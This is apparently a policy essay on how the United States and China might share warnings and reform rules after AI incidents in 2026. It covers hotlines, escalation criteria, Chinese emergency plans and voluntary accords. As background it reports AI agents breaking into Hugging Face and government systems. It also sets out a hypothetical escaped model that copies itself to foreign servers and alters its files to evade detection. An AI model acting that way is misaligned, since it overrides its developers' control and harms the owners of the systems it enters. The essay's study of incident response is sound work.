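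The rule slows China without slowing the United States, so Chinese leaders are likely to see it as a move in a race. Its supporters could answer that a larger lead gives American companies time to be careful, but this argument works only if they use that time for safety, which the rule doesn't require. The rule also isn't clear evidence of how governments behave in a crisis, because the United States has been restricting chip exports to China since 2022.

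Many people in the AI industry asked for a slower pace. On July 28, a week after OpenAI revealed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The open letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown, and Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk supported it. When Amodei published a more detailed plan in November, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026). He meant that the companies would shape the rules to their own advantage.

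These calls fit the game fairly well. The employees asked for an international effort rather than for their own companies to stop, which makes sense if holding back helps only when rivals do the same. The timing of the calls suggests that the summer's incidents influenced them, but some employees may have wanted a slowdown long before.

The agreement that followed was much weaker than these requests. On September 29, the chip company Nvidia and five leading AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Gan explains that it commits them to safety controls and audits, but sets no penalties and no limit on how fast they develop AI. It also doesn't bind any Chinese company. In Gan's model, the accord can lower risk by making companies more careful, but it doesn't slow the race, because each company still gains as much from speeding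 up as it did before.

Official statements have supported both racing and cooperation. The White House called its 2025 AI plan *Winning the Race*, and President Trump's Super Intelligence Force has the job of keeping America ahead. Yet Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that after meeting China's leader, Xi Jinping, in November, Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", and that China's account said AI should stay "always under human control". Governments can make such statements without acting on them, so the chip rule is better evidence of American policy.

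No event in 2026 fully tested the theories. The best-documented incidents involved American companies' own AI agents and did little lasting damage, so neither government had to decide whether to confront the other over an incident. Governments may also combine rivalry and coordination for a long time. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, expects rivalry and the need for coordination to remain in constant tension. It recommends keeping American technology out of China's AI development and creating diplomatic channels with China. It also recommends an exercise on when the United States might intervene to stop China's progress, which would be hard to explain to Chinese diplomats.

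### Whether "arms race" is the right description

Some analysts think "arms race" misdescribes the relationship between the United States and China. In an arms race, governments build weapons mainly because their rivals do, but most frontier models are built by private companies that mainly want customers. American companies also compete fiercely with one another, so they would have a reason to hurry even if China stopped. The two countries trade with each other, and the United States has sold China some of the chips it needs to compete, which rivals in an ordinary arms race would rarely do.

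It is also unclear what winning the race would mean. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, Jackson (2026) compares AI to a pentathlon and argues that resilience and risk management should be central to a competitive strategy. A country that builds the first very powerful model might still do worse overall if its hospitals and power grids couldn't withstand a crisis. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States concentrate on avoiding disaster at whatever speed AI develops, partly by making its AI ecosystem more resilient, rather than try to win the race or slow it.

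In the game, resilience reduces how much a country loses if it alone shows restraint. If better defences cut that loss from 20 to 5, restraint is the better choice when *p* is above about 0.56 instead of 0.83. The United States could improve its defences by itself, without trusting China or inspecting its data centres.

People who prefer the term "arms race" can reasonably reply that the same models that write software for banks can find weaknesses in an enemy's networks, and that both governments treat advanced chips as a security matter. Leaders may also act on the description even if it is wrong. American officials who believed they were in an arms race might put the chance of Chinese restraint at only 50%. Under the original payoffs, restraint would then have an expected payoff of −5 and racing would have one of 3, so they would race. Chinese officials who saw this would have good reason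 to race too.

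## Sharing warnings between the United States, China and other countries

Two governments racing each other may still have to talk on the first night of a crisis. Suppose China is one of the four countries where the American model copied itself to rented servers. The US government can't order a Chinese data centre to disconnect those servers. If it doesn't warn China, Chinese engineers will eventually find an American model spreading through their networks and have to guess why it is there.

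### What to say, what to hide and how to be believed

The first message could be short. American officials would need to tell their Chinese counterparts:

- what has escaped, when, and which Chinese companies' servers it has reached
- how to recognise a copy
- what they would like China to do, such as isolating the servers and recording what is in their memory
- what American agencies are about to do themselves
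- what they don't yet know, and when they will call again

An American warning to China should also explain what American agencies plan to do. If American cyber units started pursuing the model across foreign networks without explanation, China could mistake this for an attack.

Officials would want to hide an unreleased model's abilities, which are a military and commercial secret, and how an intelligence agency learned which Chinese servers the model had reached. The company would want to hide which safeguard failed. But China could look for the copies without most of this information. Engineers can calculate a hash, a short code that identifies a file, from the model's weights, and a Chinese cloud company could search its disks for files with that hash without receiving the weights. An agent could defeat the search by altering the file slightly, so the warning should also describe the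 network traffic that the copies produce.

China would then have to decide whether to believe the message. Suppose Chinese officials think an accident and a deliberate attack are equally likely, and guess that the Americans would call it an accident 95% of the time if it were one and 90% of the time if it weren't. The statement alone raises the probability of an accident only from 50% to 51%. Now suppose the Americans also shut down some of their own data centres and send a list of affected servers that Chinese engineers can check. If the officials think the Americans would do this in 80% of accidents but only 10% of attacks, the probability rises to about 89%. A warning is much more convincing if the receiver can check it, or if the sender has to give something up.

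### When to warn other governments

Most AI incidents don't justify contacting another government. *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes eight criteria for deciding which ones do. Officials would work through the criteria in order until they reached one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means countries should respond together, "alert" means they should share information or offer help, and "discard" means no international response is necessary.

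One of the incidents they test is the September 2025 espionage campaign, in which a group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude Code against targets in several countries.

| Criterion | Question | Answer for the espionage campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Was AI a cause? | Yes, with high confidence |
| 2 | Is the system in scope? | Yes |
| 3 | Has AI given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, have a dangerous model's weights leaked, or has a developer lost the ability to shut a system down? | No, because Anthropic kept control and disrupted the campaign |
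| 4 | Is it part of a pattern? | No known earlier case |
| 5a | Has harm occurred in a recognised category? | Yes, to infrastructure and privacy |
| 5b | Has any harm reached level 4 or 5 on a five-level scale? | Yes, level 4, so **escalate** |
| 6 | Does stopping or responding to its spread need international coordination? | Not needed |
| 7 | Does permanent damage in one country affect others? | Not needed |
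| 8 | Did a near miss reveal a weakness that other systems may share? | Not needed |

An assessor could reasonably dispute the level 4 score, since Anthropic reported that only a few of the break-ins succeeded. But a score of 3 would lead to the same result, because the case would then move on to criterion 6, which escalates any incident with confirmed harm in at least two countries.

Criterion 3 matters most when a model escapes, because it lets officials escalate before anyone is hurt. It resembles the World Health Organization's rule that countries must report certain diseases, such as smallpox, however mild the outbreak looks. California's SB 53, by contrast, mostly requires reports only after a death, an injury or property damage. Under that law, a developer that sees thieves copy its weights might never know it had something to report, because it may never find out what they did with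 them.

Criterion 4 lets officials combine small incidents that share a cause. They would look back about 30 days for a shared technical fault, 60 days for similar ways of using AI, and 90 days for the same behaviour in different companies' models. A single company can usually spot only a shared technical fault, so a central body would have to collect reports from all the companies.

Officials often won't know at first whether the damage is permanent. Gomez and colleagues recommend starting with the worst estimate consistent with early reports and revising it later.

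The authors tried the criteria on ten real incidents and variations of them. Five were escalated, two led to alerts and three were discarded. One of the discarded cases was Israel's reported use of AI to choose targets in Gaza, which the authors thought might be the most severe of the ten. They discarded it because it was military, although their second criterion doesn't exclude any field. The United States and China would need to agree on whether to include military incidents, because a military AI accident may be the kind most likely to start a war between them.

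The criteria also deliberately exclude intent, since officials rarely know it early on. That makes sense for deciding whether to call someone, but it doesn't settle whom to call. In the espionage case, the American government would hardly have begun by sending Beijing the technical details. It could have warned the victims' governments first and asked China for an explanation separately. Gomez and colleagues leave it to others to decide which institutions should do this.

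### How China would respond

If an American warning did reach Beijing, officials there would have some plans to follow. China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security with earthquakes and infectious diseases among the areas that need "mass monitoring and prevention", according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*. Two months later, Xi Jinping told a Politburo study session that China should set up systems to monitor AI, warn of risks early and respond to emergencies.

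The more detailed document is a guide for companies that provide generative AI services. The standards committee TC260 drafted it in December 2024 and issued it in September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and it covers AI-generated cyberattacks as well as models that someone has tampered with. Companies' duties follow the four stages of Chinese emergency law:

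| Stage | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Invest in emergency preparations before anything goes wrong |
| Monitoring and early warning | Watch the model's inputs and outputs continuously, with automatic tools |
| Response and rescue | Act quickly to deal with the incident |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Assess how well its response worked |

It is less clear who would act for the government. China's emergency system generally leaves smaller emergencies to local governments and brings in the State Council, the country's cabinet, for the largest. The Cyberspace Administration seems the obvious agency to lead if the problem is in an AI company's service. The police and the national computer emergency team would probably join it in responding to a cyberattack, and health officials would lead the response to an outbreak. TC260 writes standards and has no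 authority over any of these bodies.

This arrangement would work badly for an escaped American model. The guide gives its duties to companies that provide AI services, but no Chinese company would be providing this model. The cloud companies whose servers it was using would have to do the work instead, and they might never have planned for it.

The paper also finds that Chinese rules mainly target harmful content and ordinary security problems, and contain little on preventing catastrophes. TC260's separate, non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework does discuss weapons of mass destruction, and its 2025 update adds preventing loss of control as a principle. The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, have published a stricter voluntary framework. It sets "yellow lines" that call for extra precautions and "red lines" that can stop a model's release. DeepSeek has reportedly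 tested whether its models can copy themselves, without publishing the results.

The Australian charity Good Ancestors called China the only country with a national plan for an AI crisis. That is fair if including AI in a general emergency plan counts, which most governments haven't done. But Chinese authorities aren't known to have used these arrangements in a serious AI emergency, and outsiders can't tell whether companies rehearse them or whether officials would warn a foreign government.

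Countries could misread each other's severity levels, because level 1 on the American cyber scale is a minor incident, while Chinese emergency plans usually call the worst emergencies Level I. A warning should therefore describe what has happened and leave out the number.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Before Xi's state visit to Washington on September 23–25, 2026, American and Chinese economic officials in New York discussed early warnings about AI threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. The two leaders' summit ended without a formal AI agreement. Instead, each government published its own account of what they had decided (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis*).

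*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two accounts, which are very similar. Both announce a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next meeting in or before November, and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses the term "Super Intelligence" where the Chinese text uses "AI". The American wording may only reflect Trump's preferred term, but "superintelligence" usually means AI far beyond human ability, so an official who took the word literally might not report an incident involving an ordinary model.

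In a speech on November 10, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems" and that he expected the countries to exchange methods for testing models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, as EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports.

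The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That interview is the main public evidence for the agreement. By contrast, when President Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments put it in writing.

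| Subject | Best evidence of agreement | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI dialogue | Both governments' written accounts | A published agenda |
| Incident channel | Both governments' written accounts | Who answers, when to call, and what happens next |
| Sharing of test methods | Bessent's speech | A Chinese text that commits to it |
| Humans in military AI decisions | Bessent's television interview | A known written text, and any account of how it would work |
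| "Minimum guardrails" for AI | News reports of the Shenzhen talks | A definition |

Leaders can act on an oral understanding, but a duty officer in Beijing would have no written terms to look up, and each side may remember the conversation differently. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the military understanding would work. *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) reports that Trump and Xi discussed superintelligence without defining it.

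The incident channel is better documented but still vague. Bessent wants each side to be able to warn the other promptly about its own models. Two days before the Shenzhen meeting, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that officials had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. So far the Treasury has done most of the talking on the American side. If it also ran the channel, its staff would need a fast way to reach the FBI and CISA at night.

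### How earlier hotlines worked

During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, American officials needed nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one of Nikita Khrushchev's messages. The two governments set up a direct teletype link the following year. They exchanged about 20 messages over it in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. After Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the USS *Liberty*, President Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that the American aircraft heading towards the ship were only going to help. Without that message, Soviet commanders might have thought the United States was joining the war.

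The United States and China have a worse record. On April 1, 2001, a US surveillance aircraft and a Chinese fighter collided near the island of Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days. A direct telephone line had linked the two presidents since 1998, but American diplomats still spent hours trying to find a Chinese official who would talk to them. Chinese officials may not have known what had happened, and may have been unwilling to speak before their leaders agreed on a position.

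In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for a call with his Chinese counterpart. The phone line was working, but China refused the call in protest, saying the United States had not created the right atmosphere for one.

An AI channel could fail in the same ways. If an American model damaged a Chinese hospital, officials in Beijing might be too angry to accept a call, or too uncertain to say anything useful. The earlier failures lasted hours or days, and an escaped model could spread a long way in that time. One remedy is to let technical staff exchange a short list of facts immediately, without waiting for their leaders to agree on blame. China might still order its staff not to answer, but it would then miss information that could protect its own networks.

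Practice would help too. American and Soviet operators tested their link every hour by sending each other harmless text, such as passages from literature. American and Chinese AI officials could send a test message every day and run a joint exercise twice a year. This is close to the "habit of talking" that Kelly and colleagues say Washington and Beijing need. The two countries don't have that habit yet. Their earlier dialogue on AI met in Geneva in May 2024 and isn't known to have met again. Encouragingly, the September talks also produced a promise to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

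### Agreements drafted in advance

Officials talking over a hotline still need terms to agree on. Chatham House proposes that governments write "off-the-shelf" agreements before a crisis and adopt them once there is enough political support. It cites as a precedent the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which limits hydrofluorocarbons, a group of greenhouse gases. Diplomats had a full draft years before enough governments were willing to accept it.

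Such a draft would need settled core obligations and technical language. It should be divided into separate parts, so that governments could use the part on biological weapons without adopting the one on financial systems, and it should rely on bodies that can already enforce or monitor it. Negotiators could agree on the wording now and postpone the harder arguments about who pays and who enforces the rules.

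In the Kigali example, a ready draft saved time in a negotiation that lasted years, about a problem that was building up slowly. That doesn't show that two hostile governments could adopt an agreement overnight. For the first night of a crisis, the United States and China would need a much shorter agreement that they had already accepted. In a single page, each country could agree to acknowledge a warning within an hour, ask its cloud companies to search for copies within six hours, and avoid public accusations for the first two days unless it has told the other side first. They could turn to the longer draft during the first week.

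Chatham House also suggests roles for international bodies. The UN's office for digital technology could write procedures for AI incidents that cross borders, without needing a new treaty. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI could give diplomats a place to discuss drafts informally, and the UN's scientific panel could afterwards examine what had failed. Chatham House accepts that large meetings are too slow for an emergency, so it also wants private channels between decision-makers.

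The paper's preferred source of technical help is the network of national AI institutes, which already test models together. Institutes could send experts to help diagnose an incident, as the World Health Organization does in outbreaks. The paper suggests starting with countries that already share intelligence. That is a realistic start, but China wasn't a founding member of the network, so the teams might be least available where they were most needed. Even allies can't take cooperation for granted. In September, the White House interrupted the British institute's early access to American models.

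### Whether a warning helps a rival

A useful warning reveals information that the other country could exploit. If American officials tell China that an AI agent has found a flaw in water-control software, Chinese hackers could use the flaw before American engineers fix it. Sharing test methods can also help a competitor, because a good test of whether a model can hack a bank shows developers what to train for. China might also send a false warning to see how American agencies react, or to make them shut down something valuable. Bessent himself said the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

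Officials can reduce these risks by choosing what to share. They can pass on a software fix but delay describing the flaw, or explain how they run a test without sharing the questions. They can also check a foreign warning against their own evidence before disconnecting expensive systems. A government caught sending false warnings would also find it harder to get help when it sent a real one.

Chatham House suggests that companies should share information that has no national security or competitive implications. This rule is sensible in normal times, but it would exclude almost all useful information about an escaped frontier model. In an emergency, the rule needs an exception for facts that would help another country find and stop the model.

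The best reply to the objection is that withholding a warning can also hurt the country that withholds it. If China doesn't know about the copies on its servers, the copies can keep running there and return to American networks that engineers have already cleaned. This reply is much weaker when the Chinese government is the suspected attacker, because the government may already know everything in the warning except how much the Americans have discovered.

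The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with nuclear accidents. In 1971 they agreed to tell each other immediately about any accidental, unauthorised or unexplained incident that might detonate a nuclear weapon and create a risk of war. Neither had to reveal how its warheads worked. A similar agreement on AI could start with models that have escaped their developers' control, since the United States and China would both want to know about those. It could leave espionage and deliberate attacks to diplomats and intelligence agencies.

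## What governments change after a shock

Draft agreements are useful only if a crisis makes governments want them. A warning shot can lead a government to write better rules, frighten it into bad ones, or change nothing, and all three happened to some extent in the United States in 2026.

### When a crisis leads to lasting rules

Chatham House gives four conditions that affect whether reform follows a crisis:

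- *Framing:* people see the incident as a shared threat, not as one organisation's mistake.
- *Authority:* someone whom others accept as legitimate can make quick decisions that opponents would normally block.
- *Pathways:* decision-makers already have laws, forums or emergency procedures they can use.
- *Incentives:* enough powerful groups benefit from the change to defend it once public attention has moved on.

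The paper also says that reform is more likely when the harm affects all the major powers about equally, and when it occurs in a field with trusted experts, such as finance or cybersecurity. It draws these lessons from three crises.

| Crisis | What already existed | What people improvised | What lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial crisis, 2007–08 | Central banks, finance ministries, the G20 and the Financial Stability Forum | Bailouts and bank guarantees | Tighter bank rules and a stronger international board to monitor risks |
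| WannaCry, 2017 | Britain's new National Cyber Security Centre and informal contacts between experts | Precautionary shutdowns by hospitals, and the trick that stopped the attack | A centralised British cyber response, but little internationally |
| COVID-19 | The World Health Organization (WHO) and national pandemic plans | Most national restrictions and vaccine deals | An international agreement with important gaps |

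The financial crisis met all four conditions. Banks were failing in every major economy, so finance ministers saw that they shared a problem, and economists understood how trouble at one bank spread to others. Central banks already had the staff and the power to lend. Some of the rules that followed apply automatically. Regulators score the largest banks, and a bank that scores above a threshold has to hold more capital and accept closer supervision. A law could set similar automatic thresholds for AI developers.

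Chatham House calls this response a success but accepts that people still dispute how well it worked. Poorer countries had little say in rules that affected them. Reform was also slow compared with AI development. The main American law, the Dodd-Frank Act, came 22 months after Lehman Brothers collapsed, long enough for an AI company to release several generations of models.

The WannaCry ransomware attack infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It locked files at over a third of the trusts that run England's public hospitals and cost the health service £92 million. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but many organisations hadn't installed it. Some trusts shut down their own systems because central advice came too late. That evening an independent researcher stopped the attack by buying a web address that the ransomware checked before spreading.

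Britain reorganised its cyber response after the attack, but international rules barely changed because no international body had jurisdiction. This is good evidence that the changes a shock produces depend on which institutions are available to make them.

International reforms after COVID-19 were weak, and a lack of urgency can't explain why. The pandemic officially killed more than 7 million people, and estimates of excess deaths range from 19 million to 36 million. The WHO had a procedure for declaring an emergency but couldn't make governments cooperate, and governments argued about the origin of the virus and competed for vaccines. Countries later adopted a Pandemic Agreement, but its provisions on fair access to vaccines are still vague or non-binding.

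Three cases can't show which condition matters most, especially when researchers judge them knowing how each one ended. But they suggest that an AI crisis could unfold as the pandemic did. An escaped American model might damage Chinese networks first, investigators might take weeks to explain its behaviour, and each government would have someone to blame.

### The spring shock: Claude Mythos

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organisations, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had a similar model.

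The same day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell held an urgent meeting with the heads of large banks, according to Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic’s New AI* (2026). By April 10 the Bank of Canada had met the country's major lenders, and the Bank of England was reportedly planning a similar meeting. American officials could move quickly partly because Anthropic had briefed the government beforehand and many of the bankers happened to be in Washington for another event.

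The meeting produced "no rules, no written record, and no public statement", as Ovais Rehman Shah, a Cornell Law School graduate student, points out in Notice & Comment's *A Procedural Framework for Frontier-AI Cyber Risk Convenings*. The bankers left with a serious warning but no account of what the government expected them to do. Power companies and hospitals, which also depend on the affected software, weren't at the meeting.

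Formal measures took about two months. *New AI Executive Order*, by Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), reports that the White House abruptly pulled an early version of an executive order after technology leaders had gathered for the signing. On June 1 the European Commission confirmed that Anthropic would give it access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*. The next day President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which includes a voluntary review of new models. On June 5 he told national security agencies to make the most advanced models widely available to their staff, according to the Congressional Research Service.

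Two binding measures followed. On June 10, CISA ordered federal agencies to fix the most dangerous kinds of software flaw within three days and check whether anyone had already used them to break in. Such directives bind only federal agencies, according to CyberScoop. Two days later, the Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic about Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

The repair deadline was the better response. It helps against attackers whatever model they use, and would still be useful if Mythos turned out to be less dangerous than officials feared, but it doesn't cover waterworks, hospitals or banks. The order to Anthropic is harder to defend. The company said that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments", according to LBC. Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic’s AI models sparks criticism* (2026) reports criticism from both supporters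 and opponents of AI regulation.

### The summer shock: agents outside their makers' control

OpenAI announced on July 21 that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. The White House was monitoring the case two days later, but there is no public record of an order to OpenAI. Reports of other incidents followed in August and September, and leading AI executives called for slower development.

The main American response came on September 29, ten weeks after OpenAI's announcement, when Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the voluntary White House accord. The companies promised "robust internal controls", an independent external auditor, and a board committee to read the auditors' reports. "I think I'm seeing tremendous self-policing," Trump told reporters (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police'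 AI development*). He was praising what the companies already did, though he added that they understood they had to police themselves. The accord says "it may make sense to codify these steps" in law later.

Trump called the agreement with major AI developers "morally binding", but it has no enforcement mechanism, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Rugaber and colleagues report that the companies had already taken or promised some of the steps. The vice president praised working with AI companies instead of regulating them, Robles (2026) reported in Nextgov's *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Yet according to a September Nextgov headline, OpenAI agents had accessed data from the Census Bureau and the financial regulator and tried to hack the Education Department's website.

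The accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the Super Intelligence Force met the companies. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists what they agreed:

| Deadline | What each company should do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
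| January 31, 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee review compliance |

The controls at least address the right problem. They should "ensure models do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. But Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could hire an auditor on December 31 and keep every promise due that day, even if the auditor took two years to report.

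A court may impose firmer limits. OpenAI faces a class-action lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, based on a California law against computer fraud. Duball says the plaintiffs argue that OpenAI is liable even if its agents acted autonomously. A win for the plaintiffs could make developers more careful without a new law, though courts usually take years to decide such cases.

| | Claude Mythos | Escaped agents |
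|---|---|---|
| Public announcement | April 7 | July 21 |
| First known federal step | Meeting with bankers the same day | White House monitoring by July 23 |
| New binding federal measures | Repair deadlines for agencies (June 10), and the order to Anthropic (June 12, lifted June 30) | None by early December |
| Voluntary measures | Government review of models before release | Internal controls, external auditors and board reviews |

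Chatham House's conditions explain much of this difference. CISA could already give binding instructions to federal agencies, and the Commerce Department already had export-control law, but no agency had comparable power over how a developer runs its internal tests. The framing was also weaker in the summer because people could blame individual companies' mistakes, whereas Mythos threatened software that everyone used.

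Politics is another plausible explanation. On the day of the accord Trump promised never to "stifle the growth" of AI, and Duball describes Congress as being at an impasse. Two events under one President aren't enough to tell the two explanations apart. After the Medicare breach, the Australian government went further by agreeing to consider compulsory reporting. It may have found this easier because the company at fault was foreign.

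### Waiting for a warning shot

There are respectable reasons to wait for an accident before passing laws, though few people openly recommend it. Legislators who act too early may target the wrong danger, as Britain's influenza plans did, and industries adapt to bad rules in ways that make them hard to repeal. An incident also gives investigators facts to work with. The last reason is political, and Wilkinson and colleagues use it to argue for drafting agreements in advance. Governments may not accept global rules until the consequences of doing nothing become too serious.

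One reply is that the warning may never come. In a column for The Progressive, a university student who interviewed AI safety researchers argues that an AI catastrophe "might not announce itself". This is most plausible for a model that can hide copies of itself. The first biological attack of its kind could also spread worldwide.

People may also misread the warning. After the Hugging Face intrusion, people who mainly blame poor isolation will ask for better firewalls, while those who mainly blame the model's willingness to attack will want changes to training. A series of incidents that do little harm could even convince legislators that escaped agents are a nuisance companies can handle.

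The event may also be too large to serve only as a warning. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, expresses the hope that governments will prepare for an AI crisis without first needing an equivalent of the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami. After a tsunami killed about 160 people in Hawaii in 1946, the United States set up a Pacific warning centre within three years. That disaster could have been a warning for every coast, but it led to reform only in the Pacific. Countries around the Indian Ocean still had no such system in 2004, when a tsunami killed about 230,000 people. Tens of thousands of them were in Sri Lanka and India, where the waves took about two hours to arrive.

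A rough calculation shows when waiting for a warning is better than passing a law early. Suppose a danger gives a usable warning 70% of the time, officials read that warning correctly 60% of the time, and half of those correct readings lead to an effective law in time. Waiting then prevents a disaster only 21% of the time (0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5). Suppose also that an early law costs 20 units and would prevent half of all disasters, each of which costs 1,000 units. Acting early is better if the chance of a disaster is above about 7%. If the early law would prevent only a fifth of disasters, waiting is better at any probability.

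With these invented numbers, acting early is better only where legislators already know how to write a useful rule. They know enough to require incident reports, preserved logs and rehearsed shutdowns, which would help with many kinds of danger. A limit on model capabilities is harder to write well, so it would be better to draft one and wait for evidence before passing it.

### Emergency measures that stay

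Governments can also overreact to a shock. Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act 45 days after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The government later used one section, on business records, to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. That section was due to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress kept renewing it, and it lapsed only in March 2020. In 2014 a federal oversight board reported that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone programme had made a concrete difference to the investigation.

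An expiry date on an emergency power is weak protection by itself. A politician who lets the power lapse may get the blame for the next attack, while voters rarely punish anyone for renewing it. Renewal should require officials to show what the power has achieved, and someone outside the agency using it should check their evidence.

A legal claim can also outlast the measure that introduced it. According to Mayer Brown (2026), one of the two stated grounds for the June order to Anthropic was the Commerce Department's authority to set "interim controls" on emerging technologies essential to national security. Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this broad use of export law unprecedented. A future administration could cite it as a precedent for acting on a weaker threat. Congress could prevent this by saying clearly whether the power exists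 and what evidence it requires.

Haste can make rules worse. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the Transportation Security Administration issued emergency cybersecurity directives for pipelines and had to revise them repeatedly over two years, according to Notice & Comment. Issuing them quickly may still have been right, since pipelines were vulnerable, but the agency needed a plan for correcting them.

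### A checklist for the review

The United States used to have a Cyber Safety Review Board, which reviewed major cyber incidents. In 2024 it published a critical report on how Chinese hackers had got into American officials' Microsoft email accounts. The Trump administration dismissed the board's members in January 2025, while they were examining break-ins at American phone companies.

A review of an AI incident should begin within days, because companies may delete logs and the public will lose interest. The reviewers could publish interim findings after 30 days and a full report after six months. They should be independent of both the developer and the officials who managed the response.

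They should also look at private warnings such as the one to the banks. Shah proposes that regulators say in advance what would justify a meeting to give such a warning and who must attend. Regulators would then send everyone a confidential written summary, which each company's board would have to consider. Reviewers could later check what the government said and what the companies did about it.

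| Question for the reviewers | What a useful answer contains |
|---|---|
| When could someone have noticed, and when did each person find out? | A dated timeline from the first alert to the head of government |
| How do we know what happened? | The source of each important fact, with the company's claims kept separate from evidence that investigators checked |
| How bad could it have been? | An estimate for the same behaviour in a hospital, or by a more capable model |
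| What delayed the response? | The particular power, phone number or decision that was missing |
| Who received a warning? | The written text, what it asked people to do, and which exposed organisations it missed |
| Did containment help? | The harm it prevented, the harm it caused, and how certain the reviewers are of each |
| Which emergency measures are still in force? | An expiry date for each, and the evidence that would justify renewing it |
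| What can change without a new law? | Instructions that agencies can issue now, and draft wording for anything that needs legislation |
| Who will make each change? | A named official, a budget and a deadline |
| Has the problem gone away? | The result of rehearsing the same incident six months later |
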